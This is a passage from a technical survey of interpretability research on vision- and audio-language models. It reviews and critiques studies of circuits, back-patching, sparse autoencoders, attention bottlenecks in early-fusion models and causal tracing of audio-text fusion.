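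They also traced a hallucination in which LLaVA-NeXT answered yes to a question about Bolivia and the Amazon Basin, although the map it received did not show Bolivia. Using gradients, they estimated how much each feature at each token favoured "yes" over "no". The most influential image features were active on the map's legend and country names, so the model seemed to be using the relevant parts of the image. In the question, the word "Bolivia" contributed most. When they increased the activation of a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs, the model no longer gave the hallucinated answer. A feature for "Los" on traffic signs had a similar effect.

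They interpret both features as directing the model towards text in the picture. But they didn't compare these features with unrelated ones, so it is equally possible that any large disturbance at layer 25 would have changed the answer. The attribution scores connect each feature only to the output, whereas an attribution graph would also show which earlier features activated it.

### Do pictures and words use the same circuit?

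A model can answer the same question about a picture or about a text. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, used this to compare the parts of the model involved. They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B (from the French company Mistral) and Gemma 3 12B, which all join an image encoder to a language model. Each of their five tasks has a text version and a picture version:

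- counting objects of one kind
- solving a sum with two numbers
- naming the colour of, say, the third object from the left
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

The models usually did better with text. The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was with text than with pictures, so a negative number means that the model did better with pictures:

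| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.4 | −16.8 | 15.9 |
| Arithmetic | 31.6 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Colour by position | 12.6 | −3.2 | 30.1 |
| Factual recall | 5.4 | 38.4 | 14.2 |
| Sentiment | 4.8 | 28.6 | 6.1 |

A circuit here is a set of attention heads and MLP neurons, each at a particular position. The circuit was found by scoring each component on pairs of prompts with different answers. The score is the difference in the component's activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the logit difference between the two answers. The gradient is averaged over five points on the way from one input to the other. This method approximates activation patching without a separate run for every component.

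They then kept the highest-scoring components and gave all the others their activations from the paired prompt. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

F = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the paired prompt's answer. For example, if D is 6 in the full model, −4 when every component has the wrong activation, and 4.5 when only the circuit has the right ones, faithfulness is (4.5 + 4)/(6 + 4), or 85%. The circuit for each task was the smallest one with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, these circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures.

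They divided each circuit into data, query and generation positions. Data positions hold the picture or the text that describes the scene, query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last token, where the answer appears. Overlap is the number of components the two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either, rescaled so that random circuits score 0 and identical ones score 1.

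| Positions | Overlap between text and picture circuits | Faithfulness after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Almost none | Falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% | Stays high |
| Generation | 38% | Stays high |

The swap changes which components keep their correct activations. For example, when Nikankin and colleagues replaced the text circuit's list of components at the query positions with the list from the picture circuit, the text circuit worked almost as well as before. They conclude that different components do equivalent work on the question and the answer, and that the meaningful difference is in how the model processes the picture or the descriptive text.

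The circuits may be less separate than the low overlap suggests. For counting in Gemma, the text circuit contains 5% of the components and the picture circuit 20%. If the same proportions hold at the query positions, the raw overlap can't exceed 25%, even if the picture circuit includes every component of the text circuit. After rescaling, this maximum would be about 22%. An overlap of 12% therefore doesn't mean that the model leaves 88% of its text circuit unused when it answers from a picture.

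Several different sets of components may also reach 80% faithfulness on the same task, as the successful swaps suggest. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two text circuits for one task, each found with a different half of the prompts.

### Feeding later activations back into earlier layers

For each image token, Nikankin and colleagues next found the token in the matching text with the highest cosine similarity at the same layer. This similarity rose slowly with depth and became high only after the model had passed much of the image information on to later positions.

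They therefore tried back-patching, a method that *Hopping Too Late* (2024) introduced for text questions that need two steps of recall. They ran the model on a picture and saved the image-token activations from a later layer. In a second run, they put these activations into an earlier layer, so the layers in between processed the image tokens again. When Gemma was counting, for example, they put activations from around layer 36 into layers around layer 5.

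Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 points for sentiment in Pixtral. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points. Repeating the procedure on the same prompt nearly always lowered accuracy.

For each model and task, they tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one. They don't describe using a separate set of prompts to choose the combination, so part of the gain may be luck.

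The improvement could also come from the extra computation, since the image tokens pass through some layers twice. The control for this was to back-patch the text versions of the prompts, and the gain was smaller than with pictures in about 79% of cases. But accuracy on text was already 97% or more in several tasks, which left little room for improvement. A fairer control would use text prompts on which the model's accuracy is as low as it is on the pictures.

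In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) later applied the same circuit comparison and back-patching to audio-language models.

### Why can a model name a glacier but not its country?

Back-patching helped least with factual recall. To answer a question such as "In which country is this glacier?" from a photograph alone, the model must recognise the Perito Moreno Glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Late to Recall* that LLaVA models finish recognising the subject too late to recall the fact.

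They tested 14 vision-language models on 1,000 questions each and gave the original language models the same questions with the name written out. They discarded any picture whose subject the model failed to identify. Even so, 11 of the 14 models did worse with pictures. The table shows some of the adapter-based ones, including their results when the prompt asked them to reason step by step:

| Model | Language model, given the name | With picture | With picture and reasoning |
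|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 41% | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 56% |

To locate the problem, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the name or the picture and estimated which attention and MLP layers could restore the answer. The language models used early layers at the name's tokens and middle-to-late layers at the last token. The three LLaVA-style models used only the second site. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both, although it too is adapter-based. The researchers suggest that its training on more than four trillion multimodal tokens explains the difference.

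They then tested whether the early MLPs were the missing part. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that the language model answered correctly and the LLaVA model did not. They copied the language model's early MLP outputs at the name's tokens into the LLaVA model, which recovered 35% of the lost accuracy. Inserting the same outputs at random positions recovered 16%, and back-patching recovered 13%.

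The comparison with random positions is somewhat unfair. The main method inserted the outputs at the position that most favoured the language model's answer, which was correct for these questions, so it used information about the answer that the random baseline lacked. The 35% also doesn't show that the picture could have produced the missing outputs, since they came from the written name.

Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations support the claim about timing. In the three LLaVA-style models, they identified the pictured object poorly in early layers and much better in the middle-to-late ones. *Line of Sight*, however, found that classifiers could read the ImageNet class from the average image token throughout LLaVA-NeXT. The two results come from different models and possibly from different tokens. Early layers may contain the object's identity in a form that a classifier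 can detect but the MLPs that recall facts can't use.

Discarding pictures the model doesn't recognise also affects comparisons between studies. Nikankin and colleagues, who kept such pictures, found that Gemma 3 12B was 14 points worse at recalling facts from pictures than from names. Venhoff and colleagues, who discarded them, found no gap in the same model. Failed recognition may explain much of the difference between the two results.

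The same caution applies to the newer *GraphSeer* (2026), which reports that Qwen3.5-27B answered 6% and 11% of the questions in two benchmarks from a photograph, compared with 8% and 14% when the question named the subject. The model could name the subject of only 35% and 47% of the photographs, so the photograph scores reflect both recognition and recall.

### When the picture contradicts what the model remembers

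A language model normally completes the sentence "The wolf is howling at the" with "moon". In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) paired this sentence with a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. They collected over 400 such conflicts and tested LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Gemma 3 12B on them. With the picture present, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the remembered answer in only 27% of cases.

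They used the logit lens to find the parts responsible. This method multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix to show which tokens the vector favours. Attention outputs tended to favour the picture's answer, while MLP outputs tended to favour the remembered one. A few attention heads were especially consistent in which answer they favoured. The 20 heads that most favoured the picture's answer put 61% of their attention on image tokens, compared with 29% for the 20 that most favoured the remembered answer and 22% for the average head.

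They tested these heads by scaling their attention at the last token. They multiplied attention to the image by 1 − λ in the heads that favour the picture, and attention to text by 1 + λ in the heads that favour memory. A positive λ raised the share of remembered answers in LLaVA-NeXT to as much as 74%, and a negative λ lowered it to 16%. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect.

Reducing the picture heads' attention to the image did not affect accuracy on POPE, the object-presence benchmark, so these heads seem to matter for conflicts rather than for image questions in general. Across 20 pictures, Gemma's picture heads gave the contradictory object a median of 4.4 times as much attention as the background, compared with 0.9 times for random heads.

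Most of the selected heads are in the final layers, partly because the logit lens measures only what a head writes directly towards the answer. An early head that influences the answer through later layers would get a low score even if it were essential. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that the method distorts vectors from earlier layers.

Their result is hard to reconcile with the claim that image tokens hardly matter after layer 12. If late heads take the word "sun" directly from the image tokens, zeroing those tokens in the middle layers should bring back "moon". Such a change would not have shown up in *Line of Sight*, because "The wolf is howling at the moon" is coherent. Ordinary descriptions may also depend less on image tokens in late layers than conflicts do. Repeating the zeroing experiment on the wolf picture and measuring the logits for "sun" and "moon" would help decide between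 these explanations.

### Heads and neurons, or features?

These methods divide the model into different units, so their findings support different claims:

| Method | Unit | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing or steering image tokens (*Line of Sight*) | All image tokens at one layer | How long the output depends on them | Which features or heads carry the information |
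| SAE features (Zhang and colleagues) | One feature | What activates it and how it affects the output | Paths from one feature to another |
| Task circuits (Nikankin and colleagues) | A head or neuron at one position | Which parts a task needs | What each part represents |
| Copied MLP outputs (Venhoff and colleagues) | Whole MLP outputs | Whether a missing step can restore the answer | Which part of each output matters |
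| Changed attention (Ortu and colleagues) | One head | Whether reading from the image changes the answer | What the head reads there |
| Attribution graph | One transcoder feature | Paths between labelled features for one prompt | Why attention reads from a position |

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of Qwen3-VL, uses an even coarser unit. It attributes the model's output to tokens in the image, the question and the model's written reasoning, without breaking down the computation inside the model.

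Component circuits have two advantages over transcoder graphs. Heads and neurons are parts of the original model, so there is no reconstruction error and no replacement model to validate. The circuits also include attention heads, whose attention weights an attribution graph holds fixed. Their main drawback is that components have no labels. Many neurons are polysemantic, and the importance score doesn't show which of a neuron's meanings matters for the task. In a large model, a circuit with 15% of the components still has far too many to inspect.

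Nikankin and colleagues average importance over hundreds of prompts, so their circuits describe a task but can combine different ways of solving it. Yang and colleagues graph one prompt at a time, which shows a specific route but not whether the model uses it for other images.

Neurons can also serve as the nodes of an attribution graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski built such graphs for Gemma 3 27B and used one to find neurons linked to apology and distress. A graph that keeps every neuron has a replacement score of 1 because it has no transcoder errors. Researchers could build neuron graphs for LLaVA without training any transcoders. Labelling the neurons might be less of a problem than in text models, since raters in *Line of Sight* found SAE features only slightly more interpretable than neurons. For the wolf picture, a neuron graph could show which neurons on the image tokens support "sun".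 Changing the attention of the picture heads would then test how that information reaches the last token.

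## Does training on all modalities from the start change the circuits?

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared six models. In Chameleon and Emu3, which learned from images and text from the start, much of the information about a picture reaches the text through a single token, while adapter-based models spread it over many. Training history may not be the cause, because Chameleon and Emu3 also turn pictures into tokens differently from the other four models.

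### Six models and the token after the picture

Serra and colleagues use a narrow definition of "native". The model must start without a pretrained language model or an image encoder trained on captions, and it must generate pictures as well as text. Only the first two models in the table qualify:

| Model | Starting language model | How it represents the picture | Generates pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
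| Chameleon (7B and 34B) | None | Discrete tokens for local detail | Yes |
| Emu3 | None | Discrete tokens for local detail | Yes |
| VILA-U | LLaMA-2-7B | Discrete tokens based on CLIP features | Yes |
| Janus-1.3B | DeepSeek-LLM-1.3B | SigLIP vectors | Yes |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-7B | Encoder vectors | No |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Encoder vectors | No |

The released versions of Emu3 specialise in either generating pictures or understanding them, so the team fine-tuned the generating version to do both.

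In all six models, an end-of-image token separates the picture from the text after it. The token's embedding is the same for every picture, so any information at its position about a particular picture must have arrived through attention.

The team compared image and text vectors layer by layer on 10,000 captioned photographs. In Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between the two stayed below 0.10 in every layer. In Emu3 it fell from 0.2 to about 0 across the layers, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. The other three models showed a similar rise.

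They also measured how the text positions divide their attention over the image part of the prompt. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40–50% of this attention in layers 2 to 6. In Emu3, it received more than 30–40% after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, it received 10–20% up to layer 13 and less after that.

A large share of attention doesn't prove that a token carries much information. To test how much it carries, the team took a token's vector for one picture and found the 30 pictures with the most similar vectors. The overlap is the fraction of those pictures in the same ImageNet class as the original, so 12 out of 30 gives 0.4. The end-of-image token's overlap exceeded 0.4 in Chameleon and 0.25 in Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision, it fell below 0.1, while the overlap for ordinary image tokens stayed above 0.4.

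Chameleon's last image token had an overlap near zero, although it received 66–86% of the attention in the middle and final layers. An attribution graph can distinguish these two tokens because an edge's value depends on both the attention weight and what the attention carries.

### What happens when the text can't read that token?

The team then set some attention weights to zero. One cut stopped the text from reading the end-of-image token. The other stopped it from reading all the image tokens but left the end-of-image token readable. The table gives scores on 2,000 examples per benchmark:

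| Model | Attention cut | Questions (VQAv2) | Captions (MS-COCO) | Captions (Flickr30K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | None | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Emu3 | None | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | None | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
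| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Cutting off one token nearly destroyed Chameleon's captions and roughly halved Emu3's caption scores, but it hardly affected LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus or VILA-U.

Emu3's answers to questions are an exception. They lost 16% of their score without the end-of-image token and 26% without the image tokens. The paper says Emu3's performance fell by roughly half across tasks, but its table doesn't support that for questions. Questions may differ from captions because a caption needs the gist of a picture, while a question may need a detail. The end-of-image token comes before the question, so the information it holds can't depend on what is asked, and the model may have to use the image tokens directly.

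LLaVA-OneVision's score of 0.00 is suspiciously low, because VQAv2 includes many yes-or-no questions and a model that guessed without seeing the picture would get some of them right. The cut probably disrupted the model's ability to write an answer at all, so the score doesn't measure only the loss of visual information.

Activation patching gives cleaner evidence. For ten pairs of animals, the team ran the model on a picture followed by "This animal is a", then replaced the end-of-image vector at one layer with the vector from a picture of the other animal. They compared the resulting probabilities q with the probabilities p for the other picture:

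Similarity = Σ min(p, q)

The similarity score, which is 1 for identical predictions and 0 for predictions with nothing in common, peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. Patching made the new animal more likely than the original in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The same patch had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

The effect appeared only after about the first 30% of layers. Before that, the token has probably collected little information to swap, and attention in later layers can still add information from the original picture.

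### Joint training, discrete tokens or the encoder?

Serra and colleagues hypothesize that three factors act together: training to generate both images and text, training from scratch on both, and using an image tokenizer that captures local detail rather than meaning.

Generating images isn't enough to make a model rely on a single token, since Janus and VILA-U generate images without doing so. Using discrete tokens isn't enough either, since VILA-U uses them too. The cause could still be training from scratch or low-level image tokens, but Chameleon and Emu3 have both, so comparing the six models can't separate their effects.

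Which tokens can attend to which may also matter. Chameleon and Emu3 generate pictures one token at a time, so an image token can't contain information about later parts of the picture, and it also has to help predict the next part. The end-of-image token comes after the whole picture and has no next part to predict, which makes it a convenient place for a summary. With an encoder that attends across the whole picture, there is much less need for a separate summary because each of the encoder's vectors can already describe more than one region.

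The architecture doesn't require the bottleneck. After fine-tuning with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, a native model sent image information through other tokens. Its scores with that token hidden came close to its normal scores.

Comparing Emu3 with its successor, Emu3.5, would partly test the tokenizer explanation. *Emu3.5* (2025) reports that the training objective for its image tokenizer included a term that brought in features from SigLIP, so that the codes would carry more meaning. A weaker bottleneck in Emu3.5 would support the explanation, although the two models differ in many other ways.

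*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes a better-controlled set of models. Some have a pretrained image encoder, some an encoder trained from scratch, some no encoder, and some vision-only MLPs inside the shared network. The comparisons keep the language network, data, computing power and number of image tokens the same. Applying the attention cuts to these models would show how much the encoder matters.

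### Why does a text dictionary fail on Chameleon?

If image and text vectors are nearly perpendicular, an SAE trained on text should reconstruct image tokens badly. *SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training some SAEs on text alone and others on documents that mix text and images. The models included LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Chameleon-7B and Anole-7B, a variant of Chameleon with image generation enabled.

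| Model | Active features, text-trained SAE | Active features, SAE trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

In Chameleon and Anole, the text-trained SAE did worse than setting all the activations to zero. SAEs trained on both kinds of data had lower reconstruction error in all three models. Researchers would therefore be unwise to trace Chameleon with a text-trained SAE.

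Lou and colleagues attribute the 24,758 active features to image tokens that the SAE wasn't trained on. But Anole uses the same kind of image tokens, and its text-trained SAE had a normal number of active features. Something else, perhaps an accident of training, must have contributed. The Anole result also shows that a normal count doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction.

The paper introduces a cross-modal weight to find features that connect pictures with words. For each feature, it takes the K text tokens and the K image tokens on which the feature is most active, pairs them by rank, and averages their cosine similarity:

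ω = (1/K) Σ (t_i · v_i) / (‖t_i‖ ‖v_i‖)

Here t_i and v_i are the text and image vectors with the i-th strongest activations. The weight compares whole vectors, but a word and a picture can activate a feature equally even when the rest of their vectors differ. Low weights in Chameleon could therefore reflect the general separation between its image and text vectors, even if many features respond to both.

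The main experiments use the weight to select training data rather than to compare circuits. In both LLaVA-NeXT and Chameleon, data selected this way generally produced better models than randomly selected data, but this doesn't show that high-weight features represent the same concept in both modalities. In a separate test on ImageNet, the team kept only a quarter of each picture's patches. Selecting patches by cross-modal weight gave close to 70% accuracy, but so did selecting them by their number of active features.

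### Does image training affect text-only prompts?

Training on pictures might also change the circuits that a model uses when there is no picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for such an effect by removing one direction from a model's activations. The direction runs from the average image vector to the average text vector:

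v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖

During a text-only task, they change each activation h to

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

With α = 1, this removes the entire component along v. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a grid-navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on Boolean logic by 5.6 points, a gap of 33.2 points. None of 101 random directions matched the effect.

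| Model | Image input | Layers changed | Gap between effects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Discrete tokens | 5 | 33.2 |
| Emu3 | Discrete tokens | 3 and the last | 20.8 |
| BAGEL | Separate paths for understanding and generating | 21–27 | 16.8 |
| Janus-Pro | Separate paths for understanding and generating | 22–28 | 8.0 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers, because they had to find the direction differently in each architecture. For BAGEL and Janus-Pro, the table uses the direction from the image-generation path.

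The effect also appears outside native models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has an image encoder, removing the direction at layer 8 harmed some text tasks far more than removing random directions did. But removing it barely affected the navigation task, so the experiment used a different pair of tasks, one about coloured objects and one about who is telling the truth.

To find out where the direction comes from, they also removed it from text-only models. Removing the Qwen2.5-VL direction from the text model Qwen2.5-7B had a selective effect of 18.5 points, so the text model already relied on something similar before any training on images.

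They removed Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B in the same way. Navigation accuracy fell by only 2.0 points, compared with 27.2 in Chameleon, and they conclude that multimodal training introduced the dependence. This comparison is much weaker than the one for Qwen because Chameleon didn't start from LLaMA's weights, so there is no reason to expect a direction to mean the same thing in both models. LLaMA could depend on a different spatial direction, which researchers could look for by comparing its activations on navigation and logic prompts.

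The same change also harms performance on non-spatial tasks in some models. In BAGEL, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points. Setting text tokens' position along v to zero may also push them outside their normal range. Replacing it with the average position for text tokens would keep them within that range while still removing the differences between prompts.

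In BAGEL, a classifier could read spatial information from a direction in the understanding path with 73% accuracy, but removing that direction didn't hurt performance on spatial tasks more than on other tasks. A feature labelled as spatial because it reliably indicates a spatial relation may therefore play no part in the model's answer.

These experiments don't identify which circuits write along v or read from it. An attribution graph of Chameleon on a navigation prompt could be used to find candidates, which would be features at layer 5 or below whose decoder vectors point partly along v, and later features that respond to them.

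### What would a graph of an early-fusion model look like?

Nobody seems to have built a transcoder graph of Chameleon, Emu3 or another early-fusion language model yet. The closest work is *DifFRACT*, whose method also worked on a second version of FLUX and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Transcoders can therefore work at image positions, but FLUX and Stable Diffusion produce images rather than text.

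Discrete tokens would make the first step of a language-model graph easier to read. Their embeddings are fixed, so researchers could calculate each code's direct effect on the features once and reuse the table for every image. *Emu3.5* has 131,072 image codes. With 40,960 features per layer, as in one of the Gemma 3 recipes, each layer's table would have about 5.4 billion entries, or about 11 gigabytes at two bytes each.

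If one attention head carries code c to another position, its direct effect on a feature t there is, apart from normalisation,

w (e_cᵀ M f_enc(t))

where e_c is the code's embedding, M is the head's fixed matrix and w is its attention weight. Only w and the normalisation depend on the prompt.

The table would probably not explain how the model recognises an object, because a code for a patch of orange stripes may appear in a tiger, a fish or a deckchair. The model has to combine many codes to tell these objects apart, and transcoders could show how its MLPs do this. In Gemma 3, the encoder does much of this combining outside the graph.

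The drawback is a larger graph. Serra and colleagues' version of Emu3 uses 1,024 tokens per picture, four times as many as Gemma 3. At Gemma 3 4B's depth and sparsity, one picture would produce about 1.67 million candidate feature nodes, and Yang and colleagues' software would keep less than 0.5% of them.

The end-of-image token could make this manageable because it would have only 1,632 candidate nodes under the same assumptions. Researchers could first build a graph from the answer back to that token, then choose the features that matter and trace each one back to the image tokens. If the image comes before the question, a feature's trace back to the image tokens would be the same for every question about that image.

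With attention frozen, such a graph would show which image tokens contributed to the end-of-image token but not why the model attended to them. The model's choice between a red cup on the left and a blue one on the right might be easier to explain. If one token holds both colours, the choice has to depend on which heads read from that token or on later MLPs, because attention can't separate the colours by reading from a different position. The graph can show the MLPs' part.

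Chameleon would also be a good model for testing the method. If a graph showed most of the influence on a caption going directly from the image tokens to the text, the attention cuts would be strong evidence against the graph.

### How do recent models take in pictures?

Recent native models often keep an image encoder, including every Gemma 4 model except the 12B one. According to Google DeepMind, the encoder has 150 million parameters in the two smallest models and 550 million in the 26B and 31B models. The 12B model instead multiplies each patch of 48 × 48 pixels by a single matrix with about 35 million parameters, adds information about the patch's position and normalises the result. Researchers would have to freeze that normalisation to trace edges back to individual pixels.

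Alibaba describes Qwen3.5 as natively multimodal, and its developer, Qwen, mentions "early fusion training on multimodal tokens" in the model card. But in the card for the 9B version, Qwen describes the model as a "Causal Language Model with Vision Encoder". In the terms used here, Qwen3.5 is native but not early-fusion, and a graph of its language layers would start after the vision encoder, as in Gemma 3.

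Qwen3.5's design makes one part of tracing simpler than in Qwen3-VL. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) explains that the 2B version of Qwen3-VL adds visual features again at three later points in the language model. A graph of that model would need extra source nodes at those points. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 drops these later additions.

Attention is harder to trace because Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for every layer of full attention, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Linear attention keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of giving each one a separate weight. Researchers could still compute edges by freezing whatever controls how the summary changes, but they would have to adapt the software, and the graph would leave more of the model's computation unexplained.

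The dictionaries for these models also need to be tested on images before anyone relies on them there. Alibaba Cloud has released SAEs, not transcoders, for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, each trained on half a billion tokens sampled from the model's pre-training data. Qwen3.5's pre-training data include images, so its sample may contain image tokens. The independent *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* covers one layer and was trained only on text. Gemma Scope 2's transcoders are for Gemma 3 and don't fit Gemma 4.

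Transcoders may not suit some of the larger models. Gemma 4 26B-A4B and the largest Qwen3.5 are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small MLPs and use only a few for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend a transcoder at least four times as wide as the layer it replaces, but consider this impractical for such models. Neuron graphs may be a better choice. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons matched common two-word phrases in 20.1% of cases, but they almost never did in the dense models Shabalin and Piotrowski tested.

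Circuit tracing needs a model's weights and activations, so only the developer of a closed model, or someone with similar access, can build the graph. The developer's description of the input design isn't enough. Outsiders also can't tell from the word "native" where the graph would begin, since the term is used for both Qwen3.5, which has an encoder, and Gemma 4 12B, which has none.

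## How far has tracing been extended to speech and other sound?

Nobody appears to have published a transcoder attribution graph over audio tokens. Yang and colleagues trace images and text, and *DifFRACT* traces image generators. In the closest work on sound, researchers look for circuits of attention heads, neurons or weights, which have no labels. Cho and colleagues compared such circuits in audio-language models, using the method Nikankin and colleagues had applied to images. Other researchers have copied activations between runs, read words out of intermediate layers, or trained sparse autoencoders.

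### Circuits inside speech encoders

HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0 are encoders that learned from recordings without transcripts. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, searched both for small subnetworks that can do one task, such as telling 15 vowels apart. Their method gives every weight and every connection between components an on-off switch. It trains the switches and leaves the weights alone, using a loss with three terms:

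L = L_fidelity + λ_c L_complete + λ_s L_sparse

The fidelity term is low when the circuit gives the right answers, the completeness term is low when the rest of the network does no better than chance without it, and the sparsity term is low when few switches are on. The HuBERT circuit for vowels kept 7.6% of the weights and 3.3% of the connections.

The table gives HuBERT's accuracy on test recordings. "Full encoder" means the unchanged encoder with a small trained classifier on top.

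| Task | Full encoder | Circuit | Circuit in a network with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 79.8% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| Consonants | 78.2% | 79.4% | 57.4% |
| Spoken keywords | 97.8% | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| Emotion | 63.4% | 63.5% | 58.4% |
| Fake speech | 95% | 96% | 89% |

The circuit scores nine points higher than its own encoder on vowels, so it can't be a faithful account of how that encoder classifies them. Training the switches has raised the score, an effect Wei and colleagues compare to fine-tuning. The last column shows how large this effect can be. Choosing which random weights to keep is enough to reach 77.3% on vowels, almost the full encoder's score.

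The gap between the last two columns is a better measure of what the encoder had already learned. It is 22 points for consonants but only 7 for fake speech. In Wav2Vec 2.0, the random network scored 89% on fake speech and the trained one 88.7%.

### When does a recording reach the text?

In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) applied causal tracing to the language model. They tested five models from the DeSTA, Qwen-Audio and Voxtral families on questions about an animal, an emotion, a speaker's gender or the language spoken. Each prompt listed the options and ended with a phrase such as "The speaker's gender is", so that the next token would be the answer.

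Every test needs three runs. The clean run uses the recording, and the corrupted run replaces it with silence of the same length. The patched run also uses silence, but copies the vectors at all the text positions in one layer from the clean run. If P is the probability of the right answer, then

Recovery = (P_patched − P_silence) / (P_clean − P_silence)

For example, if the probability is 0.8 with the recording, 0.2 with silence and 0.65 after the patch, recovery is 0.75.

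The audio positions still hold silence in the patched run, so later layers can't get more information from the recording. Recovery at a given layer therefore shows how much of the necessary information had reached the text by then. In the DeSTA models, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15 for most questions. In the Qwen models, it stayed near zero through the early layers and rose sharply only from around layer 18. Voxtral's recovery peaked earlier than either family's on emotion and gender.

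Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could save computation in models like Qwen by treating the early layers as text processors. Their experiment gives little support for this because it never patches the audio positions. The early layers may be turning the audio vectors into a form that later layers can use. One way to test the suggestion would be to skip those layers only at the audio positions and check whether the answers stay the same.

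They also patched one text position at a time. The final token, which they call a bottleneck, had the highest recovery in every model. Some of this follows from the architecture, because a model computes its answer from the final token's vector in the last layer, so copying that vector would restore the answer in any model. The middle-layer results are more interesting, because the tokens for the answer options also had an effect there, for animals in Qwen and for languages in DeSTA and Voxtral. Processing an option may cause the model to search the recording for matching evidence.

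Replacing a man's voice with silence removes the whole voice, not only the gender that the question is about, so part of the recovery could come from restoring the fact that someone is speaking. A recording of a woman saying the same sentence would be a closer equivalent of the red and blue cups.

### Does the model recall facts the same way from speech?

SpiritLM is the text model Llama 2 trained further on sequences that mix text with discrete HuBERT tokens. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) gave it factual prompts such as "The capital of Italy is" as both text and synthetic speech. The model answered in text each time.

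They added noise to the subject ("Italy"), restored one component at one position to its clean value, and measured the indirect effect:

IE = P_restored − P_noisy

With typed prompts, the results were almost identical to Llama 2's. The effects were strong at the subject's tokens, especially in the MLPs, and at the last token in the upper layers. Training on speech apparently left the text mechanism intact. With spoken prompts, the effects were much smaller and more diffuse, although the MLP and attention layers still showed a slight effect around the subject.

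The spoken version needs an extra step because no single token corresponds to "Italy". Modica and colleagues used forced alignment, which matches a recording to its transcript and gives each word a start and end time. With these times, they could identify which speech tokens to add noise to and group the results by word.

The drop in the indirect effect may exaggerate the difference between speech and text, because the formula doesn't allow for how much there was to restore. These are invented numbers:

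| Prompt | Clean | Noisy | Restored | Indirect effect | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Spoken | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 60% |

The component accounts for the same share of the total effect in both rows, but its indirect effect is five times as large for the typed prompt. A spoken name also covers more tokens than a typed one, so restoring a single token restores less of the name. Restoring the whole word at once and reporting the share of the effect recovered would be fairer.

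Modica and colleagues say they can't tell whether the weak transfer comes from the experimental conditions or from the way speech tokens map onto text. Still, the result resembles what Venhoff and colleagues found in LLaVA-style models, where the early site for recalling facts was missing when the subject came from a picture.

### Which attention heads read the recording?

Glazer and colleagues looked for the heads through which sound affects the answer in Qwen2-Audio and R1-AQA, a related model. For each head, they added up the attention that the last prompt token pays to the audio positions:

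a = Σ A(last → j), over all audio positions j

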